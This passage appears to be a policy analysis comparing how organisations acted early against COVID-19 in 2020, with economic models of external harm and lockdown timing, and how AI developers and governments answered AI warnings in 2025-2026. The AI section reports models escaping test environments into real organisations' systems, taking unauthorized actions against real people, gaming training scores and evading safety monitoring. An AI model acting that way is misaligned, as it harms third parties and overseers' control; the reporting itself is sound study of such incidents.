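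How much an organization would lose by stopping explains the most about whether it acted early. Amazon is the best test because it made both choices at once, asking its Seattle office staff to work from home while its warehouse workers and drivers kept going in. Both groups worked under the same executives, who had the same lawyers and had heard the same warnings. The main difference was that office work could be done from home. Universities could also keep teaching remotely, while Boeing and the cruise lines would have had almost nothing left to sell if they had stopped operating.

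The NBA is only an apparent counterexample. It gave up games worth a great deal of money, but by the evening of March 11 continuing had become expensive too, because the league faced repeated quarantines and its players might have refused to play. Costco's head office is a real exception, since sending its staff home would have cost little.

Expert advisers mattered less than their prominence in these stories suggests. David Ho's advice helped the NBA start preparing six weeks ahead, yet the league played in front of full crowds until a player tested positive. Microsoft's specialist in employee health calmed its leaders on February 29, when they should probably have been more worried. Racing's medical officers agreed that Cheltenham should go ahead, and universities with medical schools closed no sooner than others. The exhibitors that left Barcelona acted earliest, and several cited the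 same WHO announcements as everyone else. Advisers seem to have mainly helped organizations act faster once something had forced a decision.

Experience in China is a weak explanation for similar reasons. It alerted the NBA in January, but Starbucks had also been through the outbreak there and kept most of its American cafes open until March 20. Huawei planned to attend the Barcelona trade show until the GSMA cancelled it.

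Fear of liability gave exhibitors a reason to stay away from trade shows, but it also gave the organizers a reason to wait for an official order, because of their contracts and insurance. Boeing and Costco had the same duties to their employees as the exhibitors did, but an employer that follows the authorities' rules has a ready defense.

Pressure from staff worked best where the employer couldn't replace them. NBA players could have ended the season themselves. Boeing's mechanics protested, but the plant kept running until a colleague died. Microsoft and Harvard seem to have acted without comparable pressure, so it wasn't necessary for early action.

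Having a single decision-maker made an organization faster but not more cautious. Adam Silver suspended the NBA season without calling a board meeting, while the owner of Washington's basketball and hockey teams said he could not act without the leagues. The chief executives of Costco and Tesla also had wide authority, and they used it to keep their companies open.

Finally, organizations moved when their rivals did. Nearly three-quarters of large universities made their announcements within the same three days, and the other big leagues stopped within a day of the NBA. F5 Networks acted alone, and its share price fell. Following rivals explains the timing of most decisions, but not the first one in each group. The organizations that went first usually had either an infection close by, like the NBA and Stanford, or little to lose, like LG.

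### Harm to other people

External harm is harm that a choice does to people other than the person making it. An infected office worker may recover in a week but pass the virus to someone who carries it into a nursing home. Even a well-informed person who correctly weighs the risks to themselves will be less careful than is best for everyone if they ignore the risks to others.

Suppose, for example, that a person chooses a level of activity $a$, from 0 for staying home all the time to 1 for normal life. Activity is worth $100(a-a^2/2)$ to them, so each additional outing is worth a little less than the one before. Their own expected harm from infection is $30a$, and the expected harm to others is $50a$. A self-interested person increases their activity until a little more of it is worth exactly what it costs them:

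$$100(1-a)=30,\quad\text{so}\quad a=0.7.$$

Counting everyone's harm, the best level is much lower:

$$100(1-a)=30+50,\quad\text{so}\quad a=0.2.$$

| Activity | Value of activity | Own harm | Harm to others | Net result for the person | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| 0.7 | 45.5 | 21 | 35 | 24.5 | −10.5 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

In this example, voluntary caution improves the result for everyone by 19.5 out of a possible 32, or about 60%. But a self-interested person won't go from 0.7 to 0.2, because that would leave them 12.5 worse off, even though it would spare others 25.

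The gap is relatively worse at the start of an epidemic. Few people are infected, so each person's own risk is tiny, but an infection passed on early can start a long chain of others. If the harm to the person is only $3a$ and the harm to others is still $50a$, the person chooses a level of 0.97, which is hardly any change, while the best level is 0.47.

An employer or a league considers somewhat more of the harm than an individual does. If 20 of the 50 units of harm fall on coworkers who might get sick, quit or sue, and the employer counts those 20 as its own losses, it will choose an activity level of 0.5. It has no such reason to count the other 30. The NBA's behavior fits this quite well. It kept playing for the first 11 days of March, although its games put fans and the people they lived with at risk, and it stopped when an infection threatened its own players and the rest of its schedule.

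In principle a government can close the gap by charging people for the harm they cause others. A charge of 50 per unit of activity would lead the person in the example to choose 0.2 without being ordered to. Liability law is supposed to work roughly this way, but a victim has to show who infected them. Hardly anyone who caught the virus in March 2020 could have done that, so companies had more reason to fear lawsuits from their own employees than from strangers. Concern for others also narrows the gap, and someone who gives harm to others half the weight of harm to themselves chooses 0.45.

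### An epidemic of self-interested people

The example leaves out time, although caution today changes how many people are infectious next week. Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020), in *Internal and external effects of social distancing in a pandemic*, built the same conflict into a model of a whole epidemic. In their model, new infections each day are

$$\beta A^2 S I,$$

where $S$ is the share of people who can still catch the virus, $I$ is the share who are infected, $A$ is the average level of activity, and $\beta$ measures how easily the virus spreads. Activity is squared because it takes two people to pass on an infection. If everyone halves their activity, infectious meetings fall to a quarter. A person who cuts back alone reduces their own risk in proportion, and ignores the protection this gives to the people they no longer meet.

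The three economists set the model so that infections first doubled about every three days, and then compared three versions of the epidemic:

| | Nobody changes behavior | People protect only themselves | Best policy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at once | Over 31% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| Day of the peak | 49 | 62 | 341 |
| Share who ever catch the virus | About 95% | Just under 50% | 8.4% |

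The last row allows for the chance of finding a cure only in the second and third columns. Self-interest alone roughly halves expected deaths compared with no change in behavior. The best policy leaves one-sixth as many deaths as self-interest. People who protect only themselves wait until infection is common enough to be a noticeable risk to them, and eventually cut their activity by up to 40%. Under the best policy, activity drops on the first day and stays moderately low for a long time.

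Starting at once is worthwhile because people first drop the outings they care about least, so they lose little from the first cuts. In the invented example, cutting activity from 1 to 0.9 loses only 0.5 in value and prevents harm worth 8.

*Nash epidemics* (2024) finds that self-interested people in a similar model distance in proportion to the number of people currently infectious and to the harm of catching the disease. If cases double every three days, the outbreak grows sixteenfold in 12 days, so people who cut their activity by 40% at the end of that period would have cut it by only 2.5% at the start.

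The size of the gain that Farboodi and colleagues found depends on their assumptions. They assumed that a cure or vaccine would arrive after a year and a half on average, and most of the benefit of delay comes from having fewer people infected before then. If no cure ever came, a little over two-thirds of people would eventually catch the virus even under the best policy. They also assumed that 0.2% of infected people die, far below later estimates for England of around 1%. The general pattern held when they changed the main assumptions substantially. In a revised version, Farboodi and colleagues (2021) put the expected cost of the epidemic at $12,700 per American with self-interested caution alone and $8,100 under the best policy.

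Americans cut back faster than the people in the model. Visits to businesses fell from 98% of normal on March 11 to 45% on March 20, while activity in the model takes a month to fall from 98% to 63%. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people were slow to understand how serious the disease was. If so, many Americans were less careful in early March than they should have been even for their own sake, and then caught up in about a week.

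The model's policymaker also knows everything about the virus from the first day and acts immediately. No Western government did anything like that in 2020. The comparison therefore shows how much a timely rule could have added to private caution, rather than what the actual rules added.

### When one party's stopping helps others to stop

Other people's choices can make a person more or less willing to stay home. *Nash SIR* (McAdams 2020) adds this effect to an epidemic model by assuming that people go out partly to be with others. When others stay home, a person has less reason to go to the office, a bar or a lecture hall, and so gives up less by staying home. But the person is also less likely to get infected by going out. Economists call choices strategic complements if one person's restraint encourages restraint in others, and strategic substitutes if it discourages it.

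A simplified version of the model shows how an epidemic can change from one to the other. Let $s$ be the share of other people who are out. Going out is worth 2 for things a person can do alone, such as taking a walk, plus $6s$ for company, minus an expected harm from infection of $hs$. The total is

$$2+(6-h)s.$$

Early on, infection is rare and $h$ is perhaps 1. Going out is then worth 7 if everyone else is out and 2 if nobody is, so people go out whatever others do. Later, when $h$ is 10, going out is worth −2 if everyone else is out and 2 if nobody is. Each person who stays home now makes the streets safer for others, and going out and staying home are equally good when half the people are out.

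In the full model, McAdams found that people who are all alike have only one stable way to behave at any given moment. The epidemic can still take more than one course, because how careful people are today depends on what they expect everyone to do later. A public statement that changes these expectations can therefore change the outcome without changing any rule or anyone's knowledge of the virus.

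The organizations that stopped early mostly faced the first kind of interdependence, as in the run of withdrawals from Barcelona and the other leagues' rush to follow the NBA. Seattle's employers produced the same effect on purpose by planning together. In such cases, a few early movers can have an effect far out of proportion to their size, and a government may be able to get most of what it wants by persuading two or three large companies.

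Retailers and meatpackers were closer to the second kind. A shop that closes loses customers to shops that stay open. When a pork plant shuts, meat becomes scarcer and the remaining plants' output more valuable. McAdams points out that essential work in general becomes more valuable as more workers are absent. Voluntary closures tend to stall partway because each one raises the reward for staying open. A binding order that covers everyone removes that reward, and some companies that would never close alone might welcome such an order.

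Amazon probably faced pressure both to send staff home and to keep operating. Its engineers had less reason to come in when their colleagues and neighboring companies' staff were at home, but its warehouses had more work as shops closed.

### Being first and being early enough

If a government acts very late, an organization can act before it and still be late. Microsoft and Amazon sent staff home 19 days before Washington State's stay-at-home order, but the virus had by then been spreading around Seattle for about a month. English football stopped ten days before Britain's lockdown, but it too might have done more good by stopping earlier.

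In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published an estimate that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 1, 2020 if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or immediately after March 16, a week earlier than it did. The Inquiry rejected the view that the March 23 lockdown was a mistake, but it thought that restrictions before March 16 might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

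The number comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They modeled the population of each of seven English regions, divided by age and stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital wards. They then adjusted the model to match the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibody surveys. In the model, the rate at which contacts spread the virus followed a straight line over time, and the slope could change only on certain dates when policy changed, including March 16, 23 and 25.

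Knock and colleagues simulated the epidemic again with an earlier lockdown. Deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. When they simulated a lockdown one week later, deaths rose to 132,800. They noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune.

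In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation said the Inquiry's summary was overconfident in claiming that modeling had "established" this saving. Neil Ferguson, one of the modelers, had also told the regulator that they moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on March 16. The 23,000 therefore describes an England in which voluntary distancing and the lockdown both began a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry replied that "established" had been too definite, but that its finding on timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

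*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also modeled starting both voluntary distancing and lockdown a week earlier. It calculated that this would have meant 34,000 fewer deaths by June 1 and cut the necessary time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. One week could make such a large difference because infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in that time.

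### Did infections fall before the lockdown?

A more serious objection is that such models attribute to the lockdown the effects of changes people had already made. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model to test this. In Knock and colleagues' version, the slope of the transmission rate could not change on March 13, when the government asked people with symptoms to isolate, or on March 20, when schools, pubs and restaurants closed. If people suddenly cut their contacts on March 18, the model could only show this as part of a steady decline from March 16 to March 23.

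Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve, so that they could estimate from the data when transmission changed. They also corrected two of the delays between infection and hospital. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began, because the average infected person was infecting fewer than one other. They concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date, but they did not conclude that the lockdown had no effect.

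Deaths and confirmed cases were still rising on March 23, but that doesn't settle the matter. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that governments impose a lockdown as a last resort while the numbers are rising, and that the numbers must fall eventually. A rise followed by a lockdown and then a fall is what one would see whether or not the lockdown caused the fall. They work backward from deaths to infections using

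$$\text{expected deaths on day }t=\sum_d(\text{fatal infections on day }t-d)\times\pi(d),$$

where $\pi(d)$ is the chance that a fatal infection takes $d$ days to kill. Their figures imply that half of fatal infections take more than about 23 days to kill, so a drop in infections shortly before March 23 would hardly have shown in the deaths recorded by then.

The same delay limits how precisely anyone can date the turning point. About two-thirds of fatal infections take 15 to 37 days to kill, so even a sudden drop in infections appears in the death figures as a decline over weeks. A smooth curve may place the start of the fall too early. Wood and Wit checked that their smoothing did not produce the result, and they say more direct reconstructions of infections agree with it. Their argument that the fall began before March 23 is fairly strong, though a difference of a few days is close to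 the limit of what such data can show.

The economist David Paton criticized the estimate on different grounds in UnHerd (2025). He cited a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and called it incredible that one extra week could have cut them by almost half. This is a fair reply to the Inquiry's summary, which attributed the saving to the mandatory lockdown. It is a weaker objection to the model itself, because the review estimated what compulsion adds, not the benefit of everyone cutting their contacts a week sooner.

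Models of this kind also don't account for people reacting to the news. In the scenario with a later lockdown, deaths climb toward 132,800 while people change their behavior only on the dates set in the model. That figure is probably too high, because many people would have seen the hospitals filling and stayed home. The error for an earlier lockdown would be smaller and in the opposite direction, since people who see fewer deaths around them may be less careful.

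If Wood and Wit are right, voluntary distancing and the milder measures did more to slow the spread of the virus in England than Knock and colleagues thought. That would strengthen the case for early private action, but the private action of March 2020 still came too late. Cutting contacts a week sooner would have saved many lives, whether people did it by choice or under an order.

*Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, estimated that Spain would have had about 45,400 deaths, with a plausible range of 37,400 to 58,000, if the epidemic's course had not changed before the mid-March lockdown. The response before the lockdown probably included some local official measures as well as people's own caution. Even with that response, Spain reported 27,800 deaths.

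## How AI developers and governments have responded to AI warnings

An AI warning is evidence, such as a test result or an incident, that AI systems can cause or soon could cause serious harm. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that train the most capable models usually acted on such evidence before a government required them to, but most of the steps they took required them to give up little of their business. They would have to give up the most to act on the warning that AI has begun to speed up AI research. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 no leading developer had slowed its research because of this warning, and no government had ordered one to.

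Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published dated accounts of what it found and what it stopped. The company is describing its own conduct, and other developers may have behaved differently. Two outside bodies partly check these accounts: METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work for the British government.

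### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without knowing whether the model needed them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's internal rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the stricter safeguards for any model with such abilities, and also for any model that it could not yet show was far enough below that level. Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had reached that level, and that it would keep testing after the release.

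Filters checked conversations as they happened and blocked help with such weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which makes the weights harder to steal because they are a very large file. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing the safeguards while its most recent model still didn't require them.

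No government had ordered these safeguards. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026, so Anthropic acted several months before either, based on a risk it suspected but had not confirmed. But Anthropic could still sell the model with the safeguards in place, though they moderately increased computing costs and the filters mistakenly blocked some harmless questions.

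### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more with Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that on April 7, 2026, the company offered the model only to a group of technology and cybersecurity companies. Anthropic feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, and it wanted defenders to find the weak points in important software before attackers had similar tools.

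In the 45 days to May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, checking, reporting and repairing the flaws took longer than finding them, and finding flaws early protects only the systems whose owners repair them in time.

Officials responded mainly with advice. AISI's *Incident Report*, from early August, mentions a joint call for action by the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also issued guidance on preparing for more capable AI. This advice was for the owners of networks and software, and did not restrict any developer.

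Anthropic also worried about its own defenses, because the model was valuable enough to attract well-funded thieves. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features until they met targets. Most teams had met them by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was a sacrifice for a company that competes on products, though it also protected its most valuable property.

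### Models that entered real systems during tests

The security push did not cover the tests that outside partners ran for Anthropic. That same April, a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems during one of these tests, and nobody noticed until July.

The models were supposed to attack imaginary companies inside a closed environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic searched its records for such cases only after its rival OpenAI had disclosed one of its own, as both Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) make clear. The events of the next two weeks overlapped with a separate incident at AISI:

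| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| July 25 | Models that AISI is testing begin to act against real people and organizations |
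| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organizations |
| July 28 | AISI detects its own incident and stops the tests |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August 4 | AISI publishes its findings |

Once Anthropic looked, it acted within a day. But the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so these might have gone undiscovered for much longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

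The government's testers at AISI were no better prepared. They had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to measure their full capabilities. In 10 of AISI's 122 test runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer who maintained one of the targeted software projects refused a malicious change.

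Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500, against 1 in 12 at AISI. These figures don't allow a comparison of how the models behaved, because AISI deliberately gave every run internet access and counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. They suggest that Anthropic depended heavily on its test environments being closed. AISI's staff stopped the tests about an hour after noticing unusual traffic. Later that day the institute cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

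Similar incidents at other developers soon became public. In August CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. By going first, OpenAI had probably made it less embarrassing for its rivals to admit the same failure, as the NBA had made it easier for other leagues to stop playing. Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI and urged other developers to review their own tests.

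Anthropic's explanation became less favorable to its models. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later it also blamed two faults in the models: they kept treating their surroundings as simulated despite evidence to the contrary, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. It had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

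The developers acted first in this episode, beginning with OpenAI. AISI is the only public body known to have found an incident, and it did so in a test it was running itself.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the public, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

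The government was the first to publicly tell network owners to act, three days before the companies' announcement. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported this in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), along with the British agency's view that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. The developers knew of the discovery first, and the NSA was probably acting on what they had told the government.

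Warning officials privately first was sensible, since a detailed announcement could have helped attackers. The warning also cost the two companies little, because the banks, websites and governments that use old cryptography will pay most of the cost of replacing it. Meanwhile, the announcement advertised how capable the unreleased models were.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In these episodes, developers responded by adding filters, restricting sales, closing test environments or informing officials. If AI is speeding up AI research, the direct response would be to do less of that research or do it more slowly, but a developer's lead depends on that research.

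Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. It warned that this could lead to AI that designs its successors without human help, "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and make it harder for people to keep control.

Anthropic's policy set a threshold for this risk. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic's models must be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or the company must expect that they will. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the faster improvement, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

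In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It judged that the report's staff survey offered little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such research was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence.

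In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

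METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter in itself. Because the threshold also covers progress that the company expects, Anthropic could reasonably have announced in August that it had reached the threshold.

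METR published its main findings the same day. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. They saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The speedup estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, and may not hold for messier work without clear right answers.

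Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and if the warning is right, it is also a safety reason, but the public and most officials have to rely on METR's word.

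The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the idea in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, while praising the company for letting METR in at all.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on November 6 that the company had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, 118 days after July 15, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

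### What slowing down would cost

Cotra's analysis gives a rough idea of how much AI is worth to Anthropic's researchers. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Let $c$ be the yearly progress from computing power and $a$ the yearly progress from better methods, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. If total progress doubles while $c$ stays the same, progress from better methods must rise to a new rate $a'$:

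$$c+a'=2(c+a),\quad\text{so}\quad\frac{a'}{a}=2+\frac{c}{a}.$$

The contribution from methods must therefore more than double for the total to double. Cotra estimates that it must become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as large, which matches the formula if methods previously contributed one to two times as much as computing power.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling that rate with the same computing power takes $3^2=9$ times as much work. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times as much work to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on about 10, but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

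If these figures are roughly right, a company that stopped using AI in its research while its rivals continued would fall behind very quickly. Anthropic has also committed $895.4 billion to buying computing power, according to the November filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion per quarter. The company expects to grow, but its growth depends on better models.

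Anthropic has asked for a slowdown that applies to everyone. Its August 31 statement distinguished one company putting safety ahead of speed from a whole industry doing so, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible." Some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to Brinsa. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October filing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Mowshowitz writes that the business plan depends on AI that improves itself, and that the company warns in the filing that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

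### Pressure from staff

Some people who build these models wanted their employers to do more. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention to the risk surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

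On November 24 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

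Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would do nothing about the acceleration of research, because developers use their internal models for that research. People outside the companies would also know less about what the models can do.

The resignations drew attention but haven't halted AI development, whereas a strike by NBA players could have halted games. When a researcher leaves over safety, the company also loses a cautious voice. If a large share of a developer's researchers refused to work, they could have more effect, though their refusal would disrupt the company less as AI does more of the research.

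### Promises to pause

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of its policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

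Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. It presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). One executive was blunter, telling TIME in remarks quoted by Semafor that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." A board member described the new policy as more flexible than a binding commitment.

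Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the fixed trigger with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports that outside reviewers can examine. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April 2 and May 26, and Cotra cites another from July. Frequent revision lets a company learn from experience, but it makes it harder for anyone to hold the company to a particular commitment.

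OpenAI had already loosened its own rules in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Dropping the general promise didn't stop Anthropic from making smaller pauses. It described several in its August 31 statement:

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or undid | For how long |
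|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded part of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its scoring | Three days of training |
| April | Froze changes to the tasks on which it trains models | About a month |
| From April | Stopped work on most new product features | Until teams met security targets, mostly by early summer |
| July and August | Stopped its own cybersecurity tests and those of outside partners on unreleased models | All running again by August 31 |
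| July and August | Took higher-risk tasks out of the training of unreleased models | Several weeks for most; some still paused on August 31 |

During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks as faulty and put them back only after fixing them. Its experiments suggest this was worth doing. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on, and the model then attacked simulated outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The company's public models did much less of this in the same simulations.

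These pauses show that Anthropic was willing to interrupt its work. But they mostly fixed faults that would have made its products worse or its systems less secure, so the company also had commercial reasons for them. None of them stopped the development of more capable models altogether, which is what the original promise covered.

### What governments required

Governments passed several laws on advanced AI in these years, and the most important are summarized below. The details of the American laws come mainly from *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, and from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

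| Law | When it applies | Main duties for developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | From August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
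| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU gave developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Illinois law was the first American state law to require annual independent audits.

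GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The American laws require developers to publish a framework but let them decide much of its content. Neither law sets a capability level at which a company must stop training, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

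The reporting rules might not have helped much with the break-ins of 2026. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the incidents, which was within California's 15-day deadline but past New York's 72-hour one, though it may have told officials sooner. But under California's law, the loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so Anthropic probably didn't have to report the break-ins. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on such models, including with fines, three days after Anthropic's disclosure.

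Governments and companies promised less in international agreements. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

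### Insurers, banks and employers

Some companies that use AI restricted it before most regulators did. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bank JPMorgan limited its employees' use of the chatbot. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In May, the electronics company Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on its devices after employees put confidential code into ChatGPT.

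The employers were mainly protecting their own secrets and complying with existing rules on confidential information. Once they could use AI without sending data to outsiders, they had less reason to limit its use, and JPMorgan later gave its staff its own AI assistant. The risk of a developer's model harming strangers played little part in these decisions.

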